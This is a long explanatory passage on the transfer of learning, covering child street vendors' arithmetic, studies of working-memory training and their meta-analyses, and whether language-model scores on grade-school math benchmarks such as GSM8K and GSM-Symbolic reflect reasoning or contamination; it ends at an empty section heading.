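People might transfer what they learn more easily after years of daily practice than after a few minutes with a story. Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann examined this in *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (1985). They bought goods from five young street vendors in Recife, Brazil, and later gave the children similar calculations as school exercises. The children got 98 per cent right in the street, 74 per cent as word problems and 37 per cent as bare sums.

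Five children are too few to support a general conclusion. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and of 471 children from Delhi schools with no experience of selling.

Researchers posing as customers bought unusual quantities of two goods, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, and paid with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out prices of 16 and 21 rupees, a total of 37 and change of 163. The child could not recite a familiar price because the quantities were unusual. The researchers then revealed who they were and gave the child some school exercises. Schoolchildren did the same exercises and sold plastic goods in a pretend market. The table gives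 results from Delhi. The last row comes from a later round with different children.

| Task | Working children, correct | Schoolchildren, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales (real for working children, pretend for schoolchildren) | 96%, 99%, 97% | 63%, 51%, 69% |
| Imagined sales, paper allowed | 76% | 96% |
| Written subtraction | 51% | 76% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Word problem about shopping, no paper | 36% | 1% |

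The word problem was meant to be familiar to both groups. Vishal goes shopping with 200 rupees. Peas cost 100 rupees a kilogram, and he takes 450 grams. Tomatoes cost 90 rupees a kilogram, and he takes 200 grams. The child has to work out how much money Vishal has left, which is 137 rupees.

Many working children calculated in their heads by breaking a problem into easier parts, such as turning 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus 43. Schoolchildren relied on paper and wrote about 100 numbers each over the untimed exercises. Some of them replaced multiplication with repeated addition or tally marks.

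Banerjee and colleagues tested several other explanations for the working children's results. Help from others was rare, and payment for correct answers made no detectable difference. Putting the market problems first lowered the children's measured stress but did not improve their abstract subtraction.

The schoolchildren's skill did extend to prices and vegetables, but it depended on a written procedure, so "no transfer" is too simple a description. They solved 96 per cent of the imagined sales when they had paper, which was better than the working children, but failed at Vishal's shopping when they had to do without it. Similarly, the digit-span expert Steve Faloon's memory worked only when he could turn the material into running times.

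The gap between 97 per cent in the market and 15 per cent on written division also exaggerates how little the working children could carry over. The two tasks required different calculations, and the researchers accepted market answers rounded by one rupee, or to a nearby multiple of five, because traders do this routinely. A fairer comparison used spoken addition and multiplication with the same numbers, either as bare sums or in a concrete setting. Working children got 64 per cent of the bare sums right and 72 per cent of the concrete ones, while schoolchildren got 78 and 73 per cent. On these matched problems, the setting changed scores by 8 percentage points for working children and 5 for schoolchildren, a smaller effect than Abhijit Banerjee suggested when he told MIT News that "the one doesn't translate into the other".

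A change of method seems to have hurt the working children most. They solved 96 per cent of imagined sales of their own goods at the usual price, 88 per cent at a new price, and 61 per cent with two goods priced in an unfamiliar way. Across these three kinds of problem, the share who used pen and paper rose from 4 to 41 per cent, and it reached 58 per cent on sums given without any context. Banerjee and colleagues think that the children abandoned methods they had mastered and tried to use school methods they hadn't yet learned well.

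A reminder was enough for Gick and Holyoak's students to use the fortress story, but hints did little for the children. Suggestions to imagine a bare sum as a market sale, or to round the numbers, changed working children's scores by no more than two percentage points, and hints did nothing for schoolchildren on the word problem. The students had failed to notice a method that they could easily apply, whereas the failure of hints with the children suggests that noticing was not their only obstacle.

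The children were not randomly assigned to markets or schools, and the schoolchildren were on average a full grade ahead, so differences between the groups may reflect more than where they learned arithmetic. Comparing each group's own scores across tasks avoids this problem.

### Does a hint spoil the result?

Douglas Detterman, a psychologist who studied intelligence, thought that experiments with hints did not demonstrate transfer. In *The Case for the Prosecution* (1993), he argued that researchers who reported transfer had usually told people, openly or through the design of the study, that the earlier material would help, so people who used it were following instructions. He believed that real transfer requires learners to see the connection without being told, and that this rarely happens.

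On his view, the result that matters is the 20 per cent who solved the tumour puzzle with a story but no hint, which is not far above the 8 per cent who solved it with no story. He considers the 92 per cent who solved it with a hint irrelevant. Everyday life gives his view some support. A student in the experiment had only three stories to choose from and could try each in turn. Outside the laboratory, almost anything a person remembers might be relevant, and nobody narrows down the options for them.

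Even with the hint, students still had to work out that soldiers correspond to rays and that dividing an army means using several weak beams. Fewer people managed this with the parade story, which matched the ray problem less closely, so this step took real work. Success with a hint is therefore evidence that a person can apply an idea to a very different subject, which is also part of reasoning, though Detterman was right that it does not show the person would have noticed the link alone.

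John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz replied in *Rethinking Transfer* (1999) that both sides were using the wrong kind of test. The usual experiment gives people one attempt, without books, colleagues or feedback. Bransford and Schwartz called this "sequestered problem solving" and proposed measuring "preparation for future learning" instead, or how well earlier experience helps people learn a new task when they have the chance.

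In one study, fifth-grade pupils and college students had to plan the recovery of the bald eagle. Both groups produced poor plans, so a conventional test would have shown little benefit from the extra years of education. But when the researchers asked both groups what they would want to find out, the pupils mostly asked about individual eagles, such as what they eat. The college students asked about habitats and the other species that eagles depend on, and would probably have learned more from an expert or a library.

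A simple way to put a number on this is the saving in practice:

saving = 1 − (practice needed with the earlier training ÷ practice needed without it).

Suppose untrained people need 20 practice problems to master a new task and trained people need 12. The saving is 40 per cent (1 − 12/20), even if everyone in both groups failed the first problem. Thorndike and Woodworth conceded in 1901 that their tests could miss this kind of benefit.

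Learning speed also has problems as a measure. Able people learn most things faster, so researchers have to assign the earlier training at random. Earlier training can also speed up learning because the two tasks share a few steps, as with the text editors that Singley and Anderson studied, rather than because it built any general ability. And a teacher who explains the new task often points out what is relevant, which Detterman wanted learners to notice on their own. Most students who read the fortress story while already working on the tumour puzzle still missed its relevance. A person or a machine may therefore be good at learning quickly but poor at noticing unaided what is relevant, or the reverse.

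### Fair comparisons with AI systems

People often fail at far transfer, even when they know the method and have practised it for years. A definition of general reasoning that required reliable, unaided far transfer would therefore exclude people. Someone could accept that and argue, roughly as Thorndike did, that human reasoning is also a collection of narrow skills. But the term would then no longer distinguish people from machines, and a machine's failure to meet the definition would tell us little.

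Holyoak and Koh's typical figures give an idea of how weak the evidence from one failure can be. Suppose that a general reasoner who has read the fortress story solves the tumour puzzle unaided with probability 0.3, and that a system with only narrow skills does so with probability 0.1. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78, and lowers a 50 per cent belief in general reasoning only to 44 per cent. A success has a ratio of 3 and raises it to 75 per cent. (The tumour puzzle itself would be a poor test for a language model, because psychology textbooks have printed the solution for decades.)

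A model and the people it is compared with must do the same task under the same conditions, with the same questions, the same number of attempts, similar aids and the same rule for what counts as correct. The Delhi children who scored 15 per cent on written division made almost no mistakes at their stalls, and the schoolchildren's scores on shopping problems ranged from 1 to 96 per cent, depending largely on whether they had paper. A researcher could make a model look better or worse than people by choosing among these figures.

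Test reports also need to state what help the system received. Success without a hint is evidence that the system can both notice that a method fits the problem and apply it, while success with a hint is evidence only that it can apply the method. A failure without a hint could come from either step, so it is worth repeating the test with a hint before concluding that the system lacks the method. For a language model, help includes a prompt that names the method, a worked example placed before the question, and a remark that two problems are alike, as in some analogy tests. It also includes anything the harness stores, selects or calculates for the model.

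## Brain training and the search for gains in general intelligence

In 2012 the company Lumosity advertised computer exercises that it said would improve memory, attention and problem-solving. The idea resembles formal discipline, the theory that studying a subject such as Latin improves thinking in general. But researchers can test a game more rigorously than a school subject, because they can decide who plays it, for how long, and what the comparison group does instead.

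Most of this research concerns working memory, the small store of information that a person can hold and use at once, as in mental arithmetic. Researchers hoped that enlarging it would raise fluid intelligence, the ability to reason and solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge. The two are closely related, and *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) puts their shared variation at 50 to 60 per cent.

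Hagemann and colleagues also tested for a causal link between working memory and reasoning by having 60 people solve reasoning problems while doing a second task. Second tasks that occupied the control of attention lowered people's reasoning scores and explained 15 per cent of the variation in them. In a similar experiment with working-memory tests, the figure was 40 per cent. Reasoning therefore seems to depend partly on working memory, but this does not show that practice can enlarge working memory, or that people would reason better if it did.

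### The dual n-back task

In the dual n-back task, a square appears in one of eight places on a screen while a voice says one of eight letters. A new square and letter follow every three seconds. At each step, the player presses a left key if the square is in the same place as it was *n* steps earlier, a right key if the letter is the same as it was *n* steps earlier, both keys if both match, and nothing otherwise. The table shows a short run with *n* set to 2.

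| Step | Square | Letter | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top left | K | None |
| 2 | Far right | S | None |
| 3 | Top left | T | Left key (same place as step 1) |
| 4 | Bottom | S | Right key (same letter as step 2) |
| 5 | Top left | T | Both keys (same as step 3) |

The player has to remember the last two squares and letters, replacing the oldest with the newest at every step. In a typical version, a block has 20 + *n* steps. For the next block, *n* rises by one if the player gets more than 90 per cent right and falls by one if accuracy drops below 70 per cent, so the task stays hard as the player improves. A session of 20 blocks takes about half an hour.

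### The 2008 result

Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues reported in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008) that practice on this task raised scores on tests of fluid intelligence, and that more practice raised them further. In four experiments, groups of young adults practised for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, while comparison groups had no training. Everyone took a matrix test before and after. Each problem in a matrix test shows a grid of abstract shapes with one missing, and the person chooses the shape that completes the pattern.

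With the four experiments combined, the trained groups improved more than the untrained ones. The matrix test doesn't involve remembering letters or pressing keys in time, so the improvement looked like far transfer to a general ability. Jaeggi and colleagues called it "a landmark result", and several companies sold versions of the training task.

In *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013) examined the four experiments separately and found the evidence much weaker. Some groups had only seven or eight people. The 8-day groups took an 18-problem matrix test, while the others took a different one with 29 problems. The 19-day groups had 20 minutes for that test, but the 12-day and 17-day groups had 10. The apparent effect of more training could therefore partly reflect differences in the tests and time limits.

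The gain was also statistically significant only in the two longer experiments, and Redick and colleagues considered the evidence clear only in the 17-day one. The 8-day experiment did include a group that practised a different task, pressing keys quickly in response to signals, but it was one of the two experiments without a significant gain.

### Why a control group needs something to do

People often do better on a test the second time, as Thorndike and Woodworth's untrained group did in 1901. A control group that does nothing between the tests shows how large this practice effect is. But people who train for weeks also spend time with the experimenters, get used to concentrating on a screen, and may expect to improve. Someone who believes the training worked may keep trying on the hardest problems instead of giving up. Gains from such beliefs are called expectation effects, or placebo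 effects.

An active control is a comparison group that gets a different training of equal length and appeal, so that only the content differs. Suppose a trained group gains 5 points on a reasoning test, an active control group gains 4, and an untreated group gains 1. The trained group gained 4 points more than the untreated group, but the active control group also gained 3 points more, so the content of the training accounts for only 1 point. In a small study, a 1-point difference could easily be chance. Researchers need to make the same subtraction when they train a language model on one subject and test it on others.

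The subtraction understates the effect of the training if the control activity itself improves reasoning, and overstates it if the activity is obviously duller or easier. Redick and colleagues chose visual search, in which people look for a letter F among similar shapes and report which way it faces. Earlier studies of more than 500 people had found that performance on such tasks was unrelated to working-memory capacity. The search also became harder as people improved, as the dual n-back did.

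The size of expectation effects in this kind of research is less clear. *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2021) compared people who believed intelligence can grow with people who believed it is fixed. After one hour of working-memory training, the two groups did not differ significantly on tests of working memory or fluid intelligence. But the study tested a general belief about intelligence, and people may still expect a particular course of training to help them.

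### Twenty sessions and seventeen tests

In Redick and colleagues' experiment, 24 people practised the dual n-back, 29 practised visual search, and 20 did neither. Both training groups completed 20 sessions. Everyone took 17 other tests at the start, halfway through and at the end. Eight of these measured fluid intelligence, and the rest measured working memory, multitasking, general knowledge, vocabulary and the speed of simple comparisons.

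Both training groups improved at what they practised. The dual n-back group's average level rose from 2.3 in the first session to 4.1 in the last. But neither training group gained reliably more than the untrained group on any of the 17 tests. The table shows average scores at the start and end for seven of the tests.

| Test (maximum score) | Dual n-back | Visual search | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
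| **Fluid intelligence** | | | |
| Advanced matrices (12) | 7.0 → 6.3 | 6.5 → 6.2 | 6.7 → 6.0 |
| Standard matrices (20) | 16.3 → 16.1 | 16.7 → 16.5 | 17.2 → 16.9 |
| Cattell's mixed shape puzzles (19) | 12.0 → 11.4 | 10.7 → 11.2 | 12.0 → 11.5 |
| Rules behind sets of letters (10) | 7.1 → 7.0 | 7.8 → 6.8 | 6.9 → 6.8 |
| Verbal analogies (8) | 4.5 → 3.8 | 4.8 → 4.4 | 4.9 → 3.9 |
| **Working memory** | | | |
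| Remembering positions of squares (54) | 25.9 → 31.5 | 24.6 → 26.8 | 25.6 → 28.9 |
| Remembering the last few letters (75) | 38.0 → 42.2 | 39.5 → 42.3 | 38.5 → 43.0 |

Scores fell on six of the eight fluid intelligence tests in the dual n-back group, six in the visual search group and seven in the untrained group, so the dual n-back group's decline does not mean that the training did harm. People may have been tired of the tests by the third round. On the test of remembering squares, the dual n-back group gained 5.7 points and the untrained group gained 3.3. A difference that size could easily arise by chance with so few people, although the 5.7-point gain would look like a success without the other groups for comparison.

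Many participants nevertheless thought the training had worked. In the dual n-back group, 65 per cent said taking part had changed their intelligence, compared with 41 per cent of the visual search group and 30 per cent of the untrained group. For memory, the figures were 78, 45 and 40 per cent. The two training groups reported similar effort and enjoyment, but the visual search evidently did not create the same beliefs. Those beliefs might have explained higher scores in the dual n-back group, but that group did not score higher, so the difference in beliefs gives no reason to doubt the negative result.

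The experiment has other weaknesses. Redick and colleagues assigned some people to groups at random and others to balance the groups' multitasking scores, and 19 people dropped out, ten of them from the dual n-back group. Three of the fluid intelligence tests had only five or six problems, and average scores on them were near the maximum at the start. The groups were large enough to reveal a medium or large effect, like those reported in earlier studies, but the experiment could have missed a small one.

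Other experiments with active controls had similar results. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, Thompson and colleagues compared 20 sessions of the dual n-back with 20 sessions of an attention task. Both groups were still better at their own task six months later, but neither had improved at anything else. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reported a six-week trial of online training in which scores on several tests rose by similar amounts whether people had trained their working memory, trained their processing speed or done nothing.

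### One improved test is not an improved ability

A matrix score depends on fluid intelligence, but also on how well a person handles shapes, whether they know the usual kinds of pattern, and how they manage their time. If a group improves only on a matrix test, any of these other factors could be the cause. For example, dual n-back players spend hours tracking squares on a screen, so they might get better at visual problems in particular.

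Using several tests of the same ability helps separate these explanations. Better reasoning should raise scores on verbal analogies and number series as well as on matrices, whereas a better way of tracking shapes should help mainly with matrices. Redick and colleagues therefore used verbal and numerical problems as well as spatial ones, and also analysed averages across tests of the same ability. They predicted that a real gain in intelligence would be largest on reasoning tests and smallest on simple speed tests, which is easier to refute than a prediction that some score will rise.

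But using many tests also makes a false positive more likely. If the training does nothing, the probability of at least one false positive across 17 independent tests, at the usual threshold of 5 per cent, is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58 per cent. Scores on real tests are related, so the exact figure will differ, but a researcher who reports only the test that improved can make useless training look effective. Redick and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 1 per cent and argued that researchers should publish every outcome they measure. Jaeggi's dissertation, which gives a fuller account of her 19-day experiment, shows that the trained group gained more on some of the other tests, gained less on one, and did no differently on four.

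People who do well on the n-back are often only slightly better than others at span tests, another measure of working memory, in which they recall a list during or after some other task. This may be why Redick and colleagues found no gain even on span tests. The weak relationship also makes "working-memory training" a misleading name, because practice may improve performance on the n-back without improving the ability it is supposed to measure.

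Practising a task that predicts an ability does not necessarily improve that ability. In *Is Working Memory Training Effective?* (Rode, Robson and colleagues, 2014), 156 third-grade children did about 17 sessions of working-memory training while 126 others had ordinary lessons. Children who did well on the training task also tended to do well on tests of working memory and school achievement. But the training produced only very small and inconsistent gains on those tests.

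### Combining the studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. Because the studies use different tests, researchers first put the results on a common scale:

effect size = (average gain of the trained group − average gain of the control group) ÷ standard deviation of scores before training.

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. IQ tests usually have a standard deviation of 15 points, so an effect size of 0.2 standard deviations would equal 3 IQ points.

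An early meta-analysis by Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme showed that the measured effect of working-memory training depended heavily on the control group. According to Redick and colleagues, the average effect on nonverbal ability was 0.38 in 12 comparisons with untreated groups and 0.00 in 10 comparisons with groups that did another activity.

*Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) later extended the analysis to 87 publications with 145 comparisons. Hagemann and colleagues summarise its results against active controls as an effect of about 0.8 on tasks identical or very similar to the trained ones, about 0.3 on other working-memory tasks, and below 0.1 on average for nonverbal and verbal ability, reading and arithmetic. Studies in which working memory improved more did not show more far transfer, which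 is hard to explain if training improves reasoning by increasing working memory.

Meta-analyses may also exaggerate the effect of training because they combine published studies, and journals are more likely to publish positive results than negative ones. This publication bias matters most when studies are small. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, found that a typical training study had about 20 people per group. A study of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect is at least about 0.9. Detecting an effect of 0.3 as reliably would require about 175 people per group.

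One way to correct for the bias uses the fact that small studies give less precise estimates. If small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, the small studies that remain will show larger effects than the big ones do. Researchers can fit a line through the results:

effect size = *a* + *b* × standard error.

The standard error measures how imprecise a study's estimate is. The value *a* is then the effect expected in a perfectly precise study. A related method uses the square of the standard error instead.

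Sala and colleagues combined meta-analyses of working-memory training in children, children with learning disabilities, adults and older adults. They counted memory tests as near transfer and tests of abilities such as reasoning, language and processing speed as far transfer.

| Comparisons included | Near transfer | Far transfer |
|---|---|---|
| All control groups | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All control groups, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
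| Active control groups only | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Near transfer remained after both checks, but far transfer almost disappeared. The corrected figures need some caution because Sala and colleagues generally chose the estimate closest to zero when the methods showed no clear evidence of an effect. But the far-transfer effect with active controls was only 0.03 even before correction. When they pooled the individual studies with active controls, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.07, and the upper limit is equivalent to about one IQ point.

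They then added video games, music lessons, chess and games that involve physical exercise, and the average effect on far transfer was again zero after both checks. The checks mattered for music lessons, where the average effect was 0.19 across all studies but only 0.03 in studies with active controls.

*Working memory training in typically developing children*, a meta-analysis covering 2,375 children, found that near transfer, the gain on memory tests, depended on how closely the test resembled the training, as Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected. With active controls, the effect on intelligence and school achievement was 0.001. Even the near transfer may not reflect a larger working memory, because people can learn strategies that work across similar tasks. One dual n-back player in Redick and colleagues' experiment who reached *n* = 10 had grouped the items and pictured each letter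 inside its square, much as Steve Faloon had turned digits into running times.

### What could still be missing

Some studies have found benefits. In 2010 Jaeggi and colleagues repeated their research with larger groups and two matrix tests. The 25 people who trained on the dual n-back improved by 0.98 standard deviations on one test, compared with 0.10 for the 43 untrained people. On the other test the gains were 0.49 and 0.29, a difference that was not statistically significant. The control group again had no alternative activity, so participants' expectations could explain some or all of the difference.

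A 2011 study of children by Jaeggi and others did have an active control. Children who improved most at the n-back gained more on intelligence tests than the controls, but those who improved less did not. Training may work only for people who make enough progress at it, but the children who improved most may also have been more motivated or quicker to learn, and random assignment no longer rules this out once the trained children are divided by improvement. When Redick and colleagues divided their own dual n-back group in the same way, neither half showed transfer, though each had only 12 people.

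Longer and more varied training might also work better than 20 sessions of one task. A 2010 study by Florian Schmiedek and colleagues gave adults 100 sessions on many tasks and reported gains on some measures of intelligence but not others. Hagemann and colleagues cite other promising results from varied training, but also a five-week programme that had no sizeable effect on other tasks. Average effects close to zero make a large benefit from the usual programmes unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about training that few people have tried.

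The timing of the tests is a more important limitation. Sala and colleagues included only results from immediately after the training, because too few studies had followed people for longer. If training made a child slightly better at following lessons, the benefit might appear only after years of schooling. This would be closer to what Bransford and Schwartz called preparation for future learning than to an immediate gain on a matrix test. To detect it, researchers would have to assign children to training at random and follow them for years. Better school results would show that the training was useful, but they could come from improved attention, confidence or perseverance instead of better reasoning, so researchers would still need to test each separately.

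## Grade-school mathematics problems and their rewritten versions

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI published GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems. A problem of this kind might read, "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, sells three-quarters of the rolls in the morning, and sells half of the remainder in the afternoon. How many rolls does she have left?" The solution takes four steps. She starts with 72 rolls, sells 54 in the morning, has 18 at noon, and ends the day with 9.

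Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that even the largest language models did badly on conceptually simple grade-school mathematics problems. Their benchmark has 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. It became a standard measure of elementary mathematical reasoning, and by June 2024 the best models scored over 95 per cent on it.

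Scores could have risen without any improvement in reasoning. The test problems had been on the internet since 2021, so models could have memorized the answers. Developers could also have trained models on large numbers of similar problems. *TinyGSM* (2023) reports that a small model's score rose from 44.6 to 68.2 per cent after training on artificial problems in the style of GSM8K, each with a solution in code.

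### New problems of the same kind

Researchers can test whether a model has memorized answers by writing new problems that are as hard as the old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of this kind, called GSM1k. Writers saw three GSM8K problems and then wrote new ones with a set number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 initial problems, 1,375 passed every check. The researchers kept 1,205 of these so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K.

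They also checked that the two sets were equally hard. People trying to pick out one new problem from among four old ones succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.

The table gives percentage scores for ten of the 63 models. The last column repeats the comparison with a different prompt, whose worked examples did not come from GSM8K. A negative drop means the model did better on the new problems.

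| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop (points) | Drop with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
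| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B RL | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

Several model families, especially Microsoft's Phi and Mistral, did worse on the new problems at nearly every size. The scores of the leading models at the time dropped little or not at all. Even Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, which it could not have seen before, so stored answers cannot explain most of its score.

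Zhang and colleagues think that the strongest models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score showed no sign of a drop, and that the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. But the score of one of Mistral's small models dropped by only 0.9 points, which weakens the argument.

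The prompt also affected the results. DeepSeek-Math did better on the new problems than on GSM8K with one prompt, and much worse with the other. Its GSM8K score was 18.7 per cent with the first prompt and 76.0 per cent with the second, probably because the first led it to write answers in a form that the scoring program did not recognise. Producing the expected format is an auxiliary demand, something a task requires besides the ability being tested.

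### How large a gap has to be

A benchmark's problems are a sample of all the similar problems that its makers could have written, so a model's score depends partly on which ones they happened to choose. The standard error measures this uncertainty. For the gap between two scores *p*₁ and *p*₂ on sets of *n*₁ and *n*₂ problems, it is

standard error = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂].

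Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on the 1,319 old problems and 86 per cent on the 1,205 new ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.90 × 0.10/1,319 + 0.86 × 0.14/1,205), or about 1.3 points. The 4-point gap is about three standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 500 comparisons.

Scores on small benchmarks are much less precise. On 100 problems, a score of 90 per cent has a standard error of √(0.90 × 0.10/100), or 3 points, so a model's long-run score could easily be from 84 to 96 per cent. The same 4-point gap between two sets of 100 problems would be less than one standard error of the difference.

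By this measure, eight of the 63 models in the GSM1k study had drops of more than three standard errors with the usual prompt. Only three did with the other prompt, and Math-Shepherd was the only model that had such a drop with both. So there is good evidence that some models had an unfair advantage on GSM8K, but the evidence about any one model is often weaker.

### Changing names, numbers and clauses

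In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates. A template for the baker problem would replace the baker, the 6 and the 12 with variables, and include a rule to keep the answer a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each problem, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models.

Another set, GSM-NoOp, contains problems with an added clause that seems relevant but should not affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are small. The total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

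| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 10.1 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 20.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names in the problems had little effect on average scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models could not perform genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated steps from their training data.

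The irrelevant clauses resemble the letter test that exposed the limits of Steve Faloon's digit memory. A model that routinely uses every number in a problem would do well on GSM8K, where nearly every number matters, and fail on GSM-NoOp. But a model might also subtract the small kiwis because it assumes the questioner mentioned them for a reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give the problems to schoolchildren, so nobody knows how many children would also subtract them.

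### Were the drops real?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, tested the 25 models one at a time. Only three did significantly worse with new names and numbers, and one did significantly better. Two of these four results may be errors, because the published scores on the rewritten problems are identical for the base and further-trained versions of both Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. Ivanova and colleagues found weak evidence of a general decline when they considered groups of models together. Adding irrelevant clauses significantly lowered every model's score.

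Mirzadeh and colleagues found significant drops for nearly all the models they tested in this way, but their method treated each score on the 100 original problems as exact. They replied that statistical testing added little to their main point, and conceded that the drops would not be significant under their critics' assumptions. Those assumptions seem more reasonable, since the claim was about mathematical reasoning in general and not about those 100 problems. But a non-significant result does not show that a model did equally well on both sets. With only 100 original problems, the critics' test would miss a true 5-point drop more than half the time.

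The rewritten problems also contained larger numbers. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys, but the template uses a total between 100 and 500. For this problem, Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all the arithmetic correctly 86.6 per cent of the time with numbers near the original size, and 82.1 per cent with the template's numbers. If other templates are similar, arithmetic mistakes could explain most of that model's 5.9-point drop. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points.

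In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models with a method that accounts for some problems being harder than others in every version. Eight models showed a significant change. The researchers confirmed that the rewritten problems had larger numbers, and when they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

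They then tried four other prompts, two of which asked for a short program to calculate the answer. Phi-2's score no longer dropped when it wrote programs, which suggests that it had trouble with arithmetic and not with working out what to calculate. The researchers found no explanation for the drops in Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral except reliance on learned patterns. A drop in the average score can therefore have different causes in different models, and only some of them concern reasoning.

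### Models from 2025 and 2026

More recent models make few mistakes on grade-school problems, however they are worded. *TEMPER* (2026) compared original problems with emotionally worded versions. GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 all scored above 94 per cent on the originals and dropped by 1 to 3 per cent on the reworded ones. With 200 to 400 problems, drops that small could be due to chance.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a new test of how irrelevant clauses affect GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the testers had Opus 4.6 write 945 new clauses. The large drop in accuracy reappeared. They then had GPT-5.5 remove any clause that a sensible reader might take into account, such as a remark that a review had reclassified three of a player's baskets from three points to two. On the 117 problems that remained,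 accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

GPT-4o had done badly in 2024, and its drop also nearly disappeared once the unclear clauses were removed. This suggests that ambiguous problems caused much of the original drop, and that improvement in newer models is not the only explanation. The evidence is limited because one language model wrote the clauses and another chose which to keep. A second model used as a check would have kept 36 per cent of them instead of 12. The filter may also have kept the easiest clauses, and 117 problems are too few to detect a drop of 2 or 3 points.

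Some of the 2024 failures were also plain mistakes. In one problem, a customer buys school supplies at stated current prices, and the added clause is that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10 per cent off the current prices, although the question was what the customer should pay now.

### How often benchmark makers check validity

Many benchmarks besides GSM-Symbolic lack statistical tests or contain ambiguous problems. For *Measuring what Matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The table shows how many benchmarks followed some basic practices.

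| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared results with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Almost half of the benchmarks came with no evidence of construct validity, and about five in six included no check on whether the differences between models could be due to chance. Nearly half of the definitions that benchmark makers gave for what they were measuring were of contested ideas. The reviewers also accepted fairly weak evidence of validity, including an author's suggestion that a design reflected what users wanted.

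Choosing convenient problems can distort results even when the scoring is sound. AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, does not allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. According to the review, a model's AIME score would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which also complicated the GSM-Symbolic results.

These percentages are approximate because the experts had to use judgment. When a second person reviewed 46 of the papers, the two reviewers agreed only moderately.

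### Finding and avoiding contamination

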